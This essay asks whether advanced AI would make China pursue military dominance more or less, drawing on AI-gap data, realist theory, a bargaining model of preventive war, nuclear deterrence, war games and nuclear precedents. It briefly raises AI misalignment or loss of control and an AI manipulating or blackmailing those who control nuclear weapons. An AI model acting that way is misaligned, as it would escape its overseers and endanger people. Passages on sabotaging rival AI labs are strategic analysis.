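# Would Advanced AI Make China Seek Military Dominance More, or Less?

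## The question and its background

Advanced AI could change both how much military power China can build and how much its leaders want. A government with very capable AI might feel safe enough to stop seeking military superiority, or strong enough to seek more of it. Analysts disagree about which is more likely, partly because they mean different things by "AI" and "dominance".

Advanced AI means AI well beyond today's ordinary commercial systems. It ranges from the current frontier through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks, to superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people at nearly all of them. Military dominance means enough military superiority to impose one's will on rivals, regionally or worldwide.

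Much of the case for the United States racing to build advanced AI depends on what China would do with the technology. If China would use AGI to subdue other countries, an American slowdown could be very dangerous. If not, one of the main reasons to race disappears, and the accidents and conflicts that a race might cause become more important in deciding whether to slow down.

### Three fears

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, an essay sceptical of American alarm about China, Panickssery collects warnings from politicians, investors and AI executives and finds several worries in them. One is that China would use AI to overthrow or intimidate other states. Another is that a richer and more admired China would attract imitators, as the United States did in the Cold War, and that much of the world might adopt Chinese ways of governing without any use of force. A third is that the Chinese Communist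 Party (CCP), which rules China, would use AI to make its rule unshakeable. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pointed out that autocrats now depend on human subordinates who sometimes balk, and that AI could remove that limit.

People often conflate keeping control of China with seeking power over other countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for example, has warned of a future in which authoritarian states use AI to "cement and expand their power". But evidence that the CCP wants to cement its power at home is only weak evidence that it wants to expand it abroad.

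Whether advanced AI would make China seek military dominance is a question about conquest and coercion. The other worries are still relevant, because a richer China could buy more weapons, and a ruling party with nothing to fear at home might behave differently abroad, though it is not obvious in which direction. Panickssery defines conquest narrowly, as the capture of the American government. A China that did not want to govern the United States could still use military superiority to take Taiwan or push the Philippines off disputed reefs.

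A related dispute is about whether the US or Chinese government would be the better owner of AGI. Tomás B. (2025) asked this on the online forum LessWrong in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* Replies discussed censorship, courts, a free press, and whether any constitution could restrain a group that controlled superintelligence. These are good reasons to trust one government more than another with great power, but they don't establish how China would use its military, because a repressive state can have little interest in conquest and a democracy can intervene abroad often.

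### First, level or later

China might acquire advanced AI before the United States, at about the same time, or later.

If China developed advanced AI well before anyone else, it might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist. Its restraint would then depend almost entirely on what Chinese leaders wanted. One reader of Panickssery's essay thinks it is obvious that China would take over the world if it alone had superintelligence and could do so easily and with near certainty. That may be right, but those conditions are demanding, and a lead of a few months in AGI would not meet them.

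If China and the United States developed advanced AI at the same time, neither would gain on the other just by having it, and each would worry about who could put it to military use faster. If China developed it later, the United States would already have had time to exploit its lead, and a large Chinese military build-up might be an attempt to survive.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses a similar division. Its phases are those in which both states pursue AGI, one has it, or both have it, plus one in which a state is on the cusp and the other still has time to interfere. The phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, and Erich Grunewald, replying to Tomás B., expects development under the CCP to be less transparent than in the United States. Rivals might therefore have to act on guesses about what China has.

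Having AGI is also different from having power. CNAS argues that neither country would become dominant automatically: it would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a reasonable cost, and sometimes the conversion might not work. The study names five channels through which AGI could shift the balance:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
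- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control, in which the AI does not do what its owners intend
- political effects that follow from the rest

Of the effects advanced AI could have, only new military capabilities directly affect military dominance. Economic growth could pay for those capabilities, and a government that lost control of its own AI might be unable to pursue dominance or any other goal.

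### Where Chinese AI stands in December 2026

The strongest public models are American, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The research group Epoch AI found, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Estimates for 2026 are similar. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones between January and May. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in May. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, as roughly equal to an OpenAI model from the previous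 December.

Other reports make the gap sound much smaller. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index, which described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. These figures compare test scores, and the difference depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 41.7% against 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language. Models get similar scores near the maximum on easy tests, so a lead of 3% and a lag of seven months can both be accurate.

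Cyber tests are closer to military use, and the American lead on them looked large in the summer. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

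Moonshot has since released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. At its launch in October, it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but those scores are on a different scale from October's.

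The gap may now be growing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, credits China's practice of publishing its models with keeping its labs close to the frontier despite this disadvantage. But The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported in late November that Chinese releases were being delayed by new American limits on the use of overseas data centres and by stronger barriers against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could be as long as nine months.

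Based on these figures, China is more likely to reach AGI after the United States than before it, though public rankings exclude unreleased models. The effect of the delay is much less clear. Armies usually take years to turn a new technology into working weapons and trained units, so a seven-month lag would make little difference. But if the first AGI quickly helped to build superintelligence, seven months could be decisive.

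### Who decides, and what they might want

The CCP has governed mainland China since 1949. The law requires the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to be loyal to the party, and the PLA takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs. A forecast of what "China" would do with advanced AI is therefore largely a forecast about a few party leaders, above all Xi. Xi was born in 1953, so the further off AGI is, the more the forecast concerns an unknown successor.

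Beijing says it will not compromise on its "core interests": party rule, sovereignty and territory (including Taiwan), and development. Party rule and territory can conflict, because a war over Taiwan might advance Beijing's territorial claim but endanger the party if it went badly.

Military dominance could mean several things, each with very different requirements. The narrowest is the power to decide the fate of Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people that the People's Republic claims but has never ruled. China would need to overcome Taiwan's forces and either defeat or deter the United States. Primacy in East Asia would mean being able to prevail over Japan, South Korea and the Philippines as well, along with the American forces stationed in the region. Global supremacy would mean being able to prevail over any state in the world.

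How much a fact matters depends on which of these scales is in question. Panickssery notes that China has only one overseas base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. This is decent evidence against a current plan for global supremacy, but it has hardly any bearing on Taiwan, which China can reach from its own coast.

Scholars of international relations use "status quo power" for a state that is broadly content with the international order and "revisionist power" for one that wants to change the order in its favour. A country can be both. For example, China could want to change who governs Taiwan while being happy with the trading system that made it rich.

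The labels describe what a state wants, but outsiders can observe only what it does. A contented state and an ambitious one that lacks the means to act on its ambitions may behave the same way for decades. Advanced AI might supply those means, so restraint before AI can't settle the question by itself. Past aggression is also inconclusive if the state acted out of fear of stronger enemies.

### Four possible effects

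Advanced AI might lead China to pursue dominance less by making it feel secure. This is plausible to the extent that fear drives the PLA's growth. If leaders are arming against an American attack, a blockade or an attempt to bring down the party, they could relax once AI had made all of those hopeless. The argument is weaker for Taiwan, because the CCP could be safe and still not govern the island. If leaders want Taiwan for its own sake, safety gives them no reason to stop pursuing it.

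Advanced AI might not affect how strongly China seeks military dominance. Chinese aims may come from history, ideology and domestic politics, which new technology need not change. AI might also turn out to be less useful in war than its builders expect.

China might seek dominance more because advanced AI gives it new options, even if its leaders' character stays the same. An invasion that they rule out today as too risky could come to look feasible, letting them act on an old wish with less risk. Panickssery concedes that a European who dismissed the United States in 1895 as a distant country with almost no army would soon have been proved wrong.

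China might also pursue dominance more because of how its rivals react. The United States, Japan and Taiwan could not be sure what Chinese AGI was for, and they would probably arm against the worst case. Beijing would respond to their new weapons, even if its original aims were modest. Some proposed reactions go well beyond arming. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A Chinese planner who read those recommendations would have a reason to want more military power.

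China could build the same ships and missiles whether it saw an opportunity or feared an attack. The two motives call for nearly opposite responses, because a strong defence discourages a state that is looking for an opportunity but may provoke one that expects to be attacked.

The effects can also occur together. A more secure China might lose interest in competing with the United States worldwide but put more pressure on Taiwan. Military spending would be a poor guide to which effect was occurring, because AI could make superiority cheaper, and the budget might then fall while ambitions grew. Rivals can also react before China has AGI, as the United States has already done with its limits on chips and data centres.

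## Theories of how new power changes a state's military aims

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about why states build up their armed forces, and their answers lead to different forecasts for a China with AGI. Several of the theories below belong to realism, a school that explains foreign policy mainly by how much power each state has. Realists agree that no world government protects states from one another, but they disagree about whether a state that becomes much stronger will want still more strength or be satisfied with what it has.

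### Why a stronger China might want more

John Mearsheimer set out offensive realism in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Every great power has some ability to hurt the others, and no government can be sure what its neighbours intend now or will intend in twenty years. Mearsheimer concludes that a state is safest when it is the strongest by a wide margin, so great powers look for chances to gain on their rivals and take them when the likely losses and risks are low enough. On this view, a great power that shows restraint usually does so because it is not yet strong enough to do otherwise.

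If that is right, AGI would make China seek military dominance more, by making dominance easier to achieve. Even a government with modest ambitions would seek it out of fear, since it could never rule out that the United States would be hostile later. Mearsheimer has long predicted that if China kept growing, it would try to dominate Asia much as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere.

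Mearsheimer thinks regional dominance is the most a state can realistically achieve, because oceans make it so hard to conquer distant great powers. The exception would be a state that could devastate its rivals with nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation. So an offensive realist's forecast for China depends heavily on whether AGI could give it that ability.

Offensive realists struggle to explain why states pass up easy gains. The United States has had the power to conquer Canada for more than a century and has not tried. Mearsheimer could answer that a country that already dominates its hemisphere would gain little security by annexing a neighbor. But that answer also gives some hope about China, because it implies that a state may stop seeking more power once its region is safe.

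Fareed Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* (1998) leads to a similar forecast without relying on fear. The book covers the United States in the decades after its Civil War, when the country was becoming one of the richest in the world but kept a small army and turned down many chances to expand. Zakaria argues that the federal government was too weak to use the nation's wealth. As the government became better able to raise money and act abroad, American leaders began to see interests in places they had previously ignored. They expanded mostly when they felt confident and where they met little resistance.

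China's government can already draw on the country's resources with little difficulty, so the lag that held America back would probably be short in China. If AGI made China much richer, it would have more foreign investments, citizens abroad and shipping to protect, and its leaders might come to see a worldwide navy as an ordinary necessity. This expansion would be gradual rather than a sudden bid for supremacy. Wealth doesn't always lead to military expansion, however. Japan and West Germany became very rich after 1945 and stayed militarily modest, but both had American protection and recent memories of defeat, which China lacks.

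### Why a more secure China might want less

Defensive realists, including Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, also start from the lack of a world government but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that conquest is usually expensive and that a state that becomes too threatening drives others into an alliance against it, as Germany did in both world wars. A sensible government therefore seeks only enough power to be safe. If AGI gave China defences that nobody could break, its leaders could safely stop seeking more power.

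China's defences might frighten other states. This is the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and their response can leave it no better off than before. For example, a missile shield over Chinese cities would hurt no one by itself, but it would threaten America's secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If the shield blocked American retaliation, China could strike first and expect to survive. The United States would have to build more missiles or find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, whatever China said the shield was for.

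Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. With AI, offensive and defensive preparations are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often virtually indistinguishable. Their paper appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference would also learn military and industrial secrets.

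It is less clear whether AI would favour attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports warnings that it could, for instance by helping states or terrorists invent biological weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, guesses that defenders would benefit more in conventional war, because attackers must cross ground exposed to better sensors and more accurate fire. An invasion fleet bound for Taiwan would face the same problem at sea.

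States already misread each other without AI. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This is only one simulation. AI could well make such mistakes more common because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so both sides in a dispute might believe they had a good chance of winning.

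Defensive realism therefore implies that China would scale back its military aims if AGI made it secure, if its leaders recognised this, and if other countries did not treat what made it secure as preparation for attack. The last condition seems the hardest to meet.

### If the party's survival comes first

Realists usually treat a state as a single actor that wants to survive. Other scholars think leaders care most about staying in power and choose foreign policy to help them do so. On this view, China's leaders care most about preserving CCP rule, and the forecast depends on how fear of losing power affects what the party does abroad.

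Susan Shirk's *China: Fragile Superpower* (2007) argues that leaders who feel insecure at home may take a harder line in a foreign crisis because they fear looking weak to a nationalist public. If so, a party that had AI and nothing to fear from its citizens would find it easier to back down. But M. Taylor Fravel's 2005 study of China's territorial disputes found that Beijing tended to compromise with its neighbours when it faced trouble at home and wanted their help. By that logic, the same party would have less reason to compromise.

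If AI made the party more secure against protest, it would also remove one restraint on a war over Taiwan, the risk that defeat would bring down the party. The leadership could then become bolder about war, which is perhaps the most worrying possibility in the regime-security view. But AI could also make the party less secure, through mass unemployment or systems that officials can't control, and its leaders might then be too occupied with problems at home to seek dominance anywhere.

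### The commitment problem

Two states can end up at war even if neither is aggressive and each knows exactly how strong the other is. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how this can result from a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

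A small example shows when that happens. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods, such as influence over East Asia before and after AGI. A war in the first period would settle who gets it in both. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second. The fighting itself would do cD of damage to the declining state and cR to the rising state. The second period counts d times as much as the first.

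If the declining state attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − p1 and keeps the prize in both periods. On average it gets:

(1 − p1)(1 + d) − cD

If it waits, the best it can hope for today is that the rising state hands over the whole prize, worth 1. In the later period the rising state could fight and expect p2 − cR, so it will not settle for less than that. At most, 1 − p2 + cR is left for the declining state, and the best possible peace is worth:

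1 + d(1 − p2 + cR)

Attacking is better than even this very generous peace if:

d(p2 − p1) > p1 + cD + d·cR

The left side is the size of the coming power shift, weighted by how much the future matters. The right side contains what discourages an attack: the rising state's present strength, the cost of fighting now, and the cost that would make the rising state settle for less later.

Let d = 1, p1 = 0.2, p2 = 0.9 and each side's cost be 0.1. The shift is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.4, so the declining state attacks. War is worth 1.5 to it and the best peace only 1.2. If nuclear weapons raise the cost to 0.5 each, the threshold becomes 1.2 and the declining state keeps the peace. The break-even point is a cost of 0.25 each. Other assumptions give other results:

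| Case | d | p1 | p2 | Cost to each | Weighted shift | Threshold | Declining state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap war | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Attacks |
| Nuclear-scale costs | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Waits |
| Smaller power shift | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Waits |
| Rising state already stronger | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Waits |
| Future matters five times as much | 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | Attacks |

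The last case matters for arguments about superintelligence, because people who believe superintelligence will decide the whole future are in effect choosing a very large d. With a large enough d, even costs of 0.5 don't prevent an attack. But a nuclear war would also do lasting damage. If the cost of fighting now grew fivefold along with the value of the future, the threshold would be 5.2 and the declining state would wait.

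**China rising.** If AGI is about to help China gain on the United States, the United States is the declining state and has the motive to attack. China has strong reason to avoid a war, because waiting will make it stronger. If war would do little damage, China would give up the whole prize today to get 0.8 tomorrow. It would probably get this by threatening war, since both sides would know who was likely to win.

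If China made modest demands before AGI and larger ones afterwards, that would therefore fit the theory well, even if its leaders' aims never changed. China might still build up its forces before AGI if it expected AGI and wanted only to reach it safely, because raising p1 from 0.2 to 0.4 is enough to deter the American attack in the table.

**China falling behind.** In this case the United States is the rising state, which is closer to the position in late 2026 if American labs are pulling away. With the low-cost war numbers, China attacks, but those numbers give it an 80% chance of winning today. If the odds today were even, with p2 still 0.9 and costs still 0.1, the shift would be 0.4, below the threshold of 0.7, so China would wait.

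That result assumes that Washington would concede everything in dispute to avoid a war, but it almost certainly wouldn't give up Taiwan to compensate China for American progress in AI. If China got only half of the prize today, peace would be worth 0.7 to it and war 0.9, so it would attack. A China that was losing the AI race could therefore become more dangerous in the short run without any new ambition.

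China could also attack the source of the shift instead of starting a general war. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same 2025 collection as Fearon, lists labs, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and researchers as possible targets, and cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and missile strikes as possible means. Some of these methods are cheap and hard to trace. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another's bids for superintelligence by threatening such attacks, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes two steps in this argument, that China would sabotage an American project to avoid being disempowered and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

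Both steps are open to doubt. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and use them better. Attacking the leader would then be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. China has recently followed a few months behind the Americans, which fits the idea of letting them go first, although it may reflect a shortage of chips more than a strategy.

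A rising state can try to make its promises of restraint believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit itself not to trample its rivals after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It concludes that this would be hard if rivals were very confident that the United States would both gain such an advantage and abuse it. If they were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, measures of restraint might keep them from becoming afraid enough to attack. The same reasoning applies to promises from Beijing, but outsiders can see less of what happens in China than in the United States.

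Other remedies are stranger. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) uses a longer version of the bargaining model to show why a rising power might keep a trade barrier that costs it money, because the barrier reduces what its rival could win in a war. This would help less with AI, because a rival that wanted to destroy a data centre would not care about the spoils. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might let states make binding commitments. That would address the underlying problem, but a state would first have to trust the AI that enforced the deal.

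### How much power AGI would bring

Everything in the example depends on how far AGI would move p2 away from p1, and on whether it would make war cheaper. The five channels that CNAS identifies would work on these quantities in different ways:

- Economic growth would raise p2 slowly, as money became ships and missiles.
- New military capabilities could raise it faster, and might reduce the cost of fighting.
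- Influence over the world's information could weaken a rival's alliances or its will to resist, with no change in anyone's weapons.
- Misalignment or loss of control could make the state that built AGI weaker, so that p2 fell.
- Political effects, such as unrest over lost jobs, could help or hurt either side.

CNAS sees limits on how far a state can turn AGI into power. These limits could keep the shift in power small, and a small shift makes an early attack less attractive. They are therefore a reason to worry less about preventive war as well as about dominance.

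The phases in the study also differ in how tempting an attack would be. While both countries are still pursuing AGI, neither knows which of them is rising. The danger is probably greatest when one is on the cusp of AGI, because its rival can see the shift coming and still has time to stop it. After one country has AGI, an attack might come too late, unless turning the technology into military power takes years. Once both have it, there is much less reason for a preventive attack. But a government that misjudged the phase could attack a rival that was nowhere near AGI, or keep waiting after its best chance to attack had passed.

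### Would nuclear deterrence survive AGI?

In the worked example, nuclear weapons keep the peace by making war damaging even for the likely winner. Fearon argues in a 2025 paper that AGI would not change this, and applies the argument to everything from current models to superintelligence.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear arsenal makes it quite safe from invasion. Against a nuclear-armed state, a richer or better-armed enemy gains little from its advantages. By extension, China still could not safely invade the United States even if AGI multiplied China's economy several times over.

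AGI could change this by making it possible to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or to defend against them almost perfectly. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right the first time, with no way to test the whole plan. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

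The defender could also make its nuclear forces harder to disable by adding decoys, cutting its launch systems off from outside networks more thoroughly, or even putting missile submarines in large lakes, where no enemy could hunt them. A missile shield would be no more reliable, because hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into enemy cities or hide them on the seabed. Fearon points out that governments have never managed to stop drug smuggling.

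These examples reflect general limits on what any intelligence could do. AGI would have to obey the laws of physics. It could not predict a choice that a general made by tossing a coin in private, forecast the outcome of a very complex process without information that nobody has, or estimate the odds of an event with no precedent. Even with a brilliant weapon design, a state would still have to fund it, manufacture it and get its army to adopt it, which would require thousands of people with conflicting interests to change what they do.

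Those who expect a decisive strategic advantage think this underrates superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile shield, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could produce these capabilities very quickly. Speed is the best reply to Fearon, because a defender needs time to build decoys and change its procedures. If superintelligence did decades of military research in a year or two, a defender without it might not know what to build.

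The reply is only partly convincing. The attacker also needs time for factories and training, and several of the countermeasures are old and cheap. A state that feared losing its deterrent could hide more warheads without understanding its enemy's new sensors. The attacker's plan would also still need testing. Without it, a Chinese leader would have to risk dozens of cities on an AI's prediction that the plan would work. Leaders might eventually trust an AI that had been right about everything else, but this would take extraordinary confidence.

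Decoys and submarines would not help if an AI could manipulate or blackmail the people who control the weapons. Fearon accepts that he has no answer to this, but he regards large-scale mind control as fanciful. That view is a guess about how persuasive a machine could become, and people who expect much more from superintelligence will reasonably find it less convincing.

Fearon is probably right about worldwide dominance, at least against AGI and against a lead of months. Regional dominance is different because nuclear weapons protect a country's own survival well, but are much less effective at protecting places it cares less about. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which states bid by running risks, so the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. China might care more than the United States about Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons of its own.

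Fearon gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where AGI could matter, because better targeting could help China disable American forces early on. He expects defenders to adapt by dispersing and hiding their missiles, but says that how much time they have to do so could be important. AGI could therefore make regional dominance more tempting to China while leaving global supremacy out of reach.

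### Beliefs can cause a war even if they are false

Chinese and American leaders will act on what they think AGI can do, and Mueller stresses that these beliefs matter more for stability than the real pace of progress. Even if a disarming strike were impossible, a government that feared one might attack the country it believed was about to become capable of it. Mueller compares a China facing decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

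A RAND study of preventive attack, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, concludes that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever gets there first. American advocates of racing to build AGI want Washington to hold much the same beliefs, and Chinese leaders can read their arguments too.

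Beliefs can also ease tensions. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, another paper from the University of Pennsylvania, argues that smarter and faster decisions would bring less military advantage than people expect. If policymakers agreed, they would have little reason to race in secret or strike first. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell the military value of AGI. He admits that this will be difficult, because companies trying to impress investors have good reason to oversell it.

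Experts disagree about whether a faster AI race would reduce uncertainty about rivals' capabilities. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that the period before AGI is the most dangerous because each side can only guess what the other has, so a quick and open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes people cut corners on safety and security. An open race would reduce some of the guesswork, but countries that believe they are competing for dominance have strong reasons to keep their progress secret, so a fast race may be much easier to achieve than an open one.

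### What players do in war games

War games provide some evidence on how people act on these beliefs. RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI. According to Girven's account of the platform, RAND staff held 52 sessions across nine crisis scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each game simulates a meeting of the senior officials of the US National Security Council, who must recommend a response to the president, according to another RAND report.

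*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from American intelligence that the CCP had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

Players often recommended more investment, looser energy regulation and giving labs access to sensitive or classified data. They split over how to treat China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Players' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Players who worried more about AI safety were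 willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

The games are fairly good evidence that beliefs about a first-mover advantage push people towards riskier choices, at least when the choices have no real consequences. They are hardly any evidence of what China would do, because the players took the part of American officials and China's decision to launch its programme was already part of RAND's scenario. They do illustrate how American officials might react to Chinese AI, and therefore what Chinese leaders might have to fear.

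Another game, Intelligence Rising, does include a team playing China, alongside teams playing the United States and other actors in the AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments which saw themselves as falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". This matches what the commitment problem predicts for a declining state. But the games probably exaggerate the risk, because players don't suffer the losses of a real war and attacking is more interesting than waiting.

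### Making an attack pointless

If a belief in decisive advantage is dangerous even when it is false, a government can try to weaken the belief or prepare for rivals who hold it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend preparing. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. The strategy is inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

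Unlike most military measures, resilience gives the other side little reason to be afraid. Mueller observes that protecting an AI industry adds little offensive power, whereas the forces needed to threaten retaliation can set off a security dilemma. But protection conflicts with some kinds of reassurance, since a country might calm its rivals by leaving its data centres open to attack as a guarantee of its good behaviour.

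China could follow a rideout strategy too. If its leaders believed they could survive an American lead in AGI, they would have less reason to attack the American programme or to seize Taiwan before the balance of power shifted.

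## How states behaved after acquiring nuclear weapons

Researchers can only estimate from models and war games how leaders would react to AGI, but they can study how states behaved after acquiring nuclear weapons. Ten states, including China, have built them since 1945, and their experience is the closest precedent for a country suddenly gaining a transformative military technology.

The theory of the nuclear revolution, which Waltz and Jervis helped to develop, applies defensive realism to the bomb. A state that can always retaliate has little reason to fear invasion, so it should care less about allies, buffer territory and the conventional military balance. S. Paul Kapur, a scholar of South Asian security, argues that a weak state with territorial ambitions will instead use the bomb's protection to attack. *Nuclear Reactions* (Bell 2021) argues that neither theory can explain why nuclear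 states have behaved so differently from one another. Bell thinks states keep their existing goals and use the bomb to pursue them at lower risk.

### Six uses of the bomb

Bell distinguished five effects in a 2014 draft of *Beyond Emboldenment* and added a sixth, compromise, in the published article (2015):

- Aggression means pushing harder in an existing dispute. In 1999 Pakistani troops seized positions in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India had answered a similar operation in 1965 by invading Pakistan, but this time it kept its forces on its own side of the line.
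- Expansion means taking on new interests, allies or enemies. After 1945 the United States, which had long avoided alliances, built a worldwide network of them.
- Independence means acting against an ally's wishes. France left NATO's military command in 1966, two years after it became able to deliver nuclear weapons.
- Bolstering means strengthening an existing ally. China gave Pakistan a weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs, to help it against India.
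- Steadfastness means refusing to back down. When Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, Israel raised the alert level of its nuclear-capable missiles, which helped to bring American supplies and may have restrained Syria.
- Compromise means accepting less in an existing dispute, because territory matters less to a state that nobody dares to invade. The Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe and Afghanistan is a possible example, but scholars dispute whether nuclear weapons had much to do with it.

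If advanced AI made China feel safe enough to want less, China would become more willing to compromise. Of the possible effects of acquiring nuclear weapons, this one has the weakest evidence. Bell doubts that any state has clearly responded to the bomb in this way, although he sees a limited element of it in American policy at the end of the Second World War. This weakens the hope that security alone reduces ambition, but it isn't conclusive. The states that acquire nuclear weapons are probably those with the most use for them, and restraint is hard to detect because a government's decision not to start a dispute may leave no trace in the archives.

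The bomb could produce these effects by making opponents afraid to escalate, by freeing troops who used to guard against invasion, and by giving the officials who campaigned for it a reason to show that it was worth having. Pakistan's army controlled the nuclear programme and then planned the 1999 operation.

Bell predicts how a state will behave from its situation when it gets the bomb. A state that is at war or faces a serious threat to its territory will use the bomb to act more aggressively and stand firmer against its enemy. A safer state with a powerful protector will seek independence from it. A safe state that is also rising will expand, stand firm and bolster its allies, while a declining one will only try to hold on to what it has.

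Bell's theory fits Pakistan, France and South Africa fairly well. South Africa fought more boldly in Angola after it acquired the bomb in the late 1970s, because it feared Soviet intervention less. India's foreign policy also became more ambitious, as the theory predicts, but the Cold War was ending at the same time and could explain the change. The theory fits Israel only partly and, as Bell admits, hardly fits China at all.

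### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. No country has come closer to a decisive strategic advantage, so its behavior in those years is some guide to what China might do if it had AGI first.

While the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, some American journalists, senators and senior officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that America could force every other country to disarm. The government rejected these ideas, partly because it had few bombs and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun Europe at the start of any war. The American war plan of 1947 called for 34 bombs on 24 cities, and by 1949 the plan called for 220 bombs on 104 cities.

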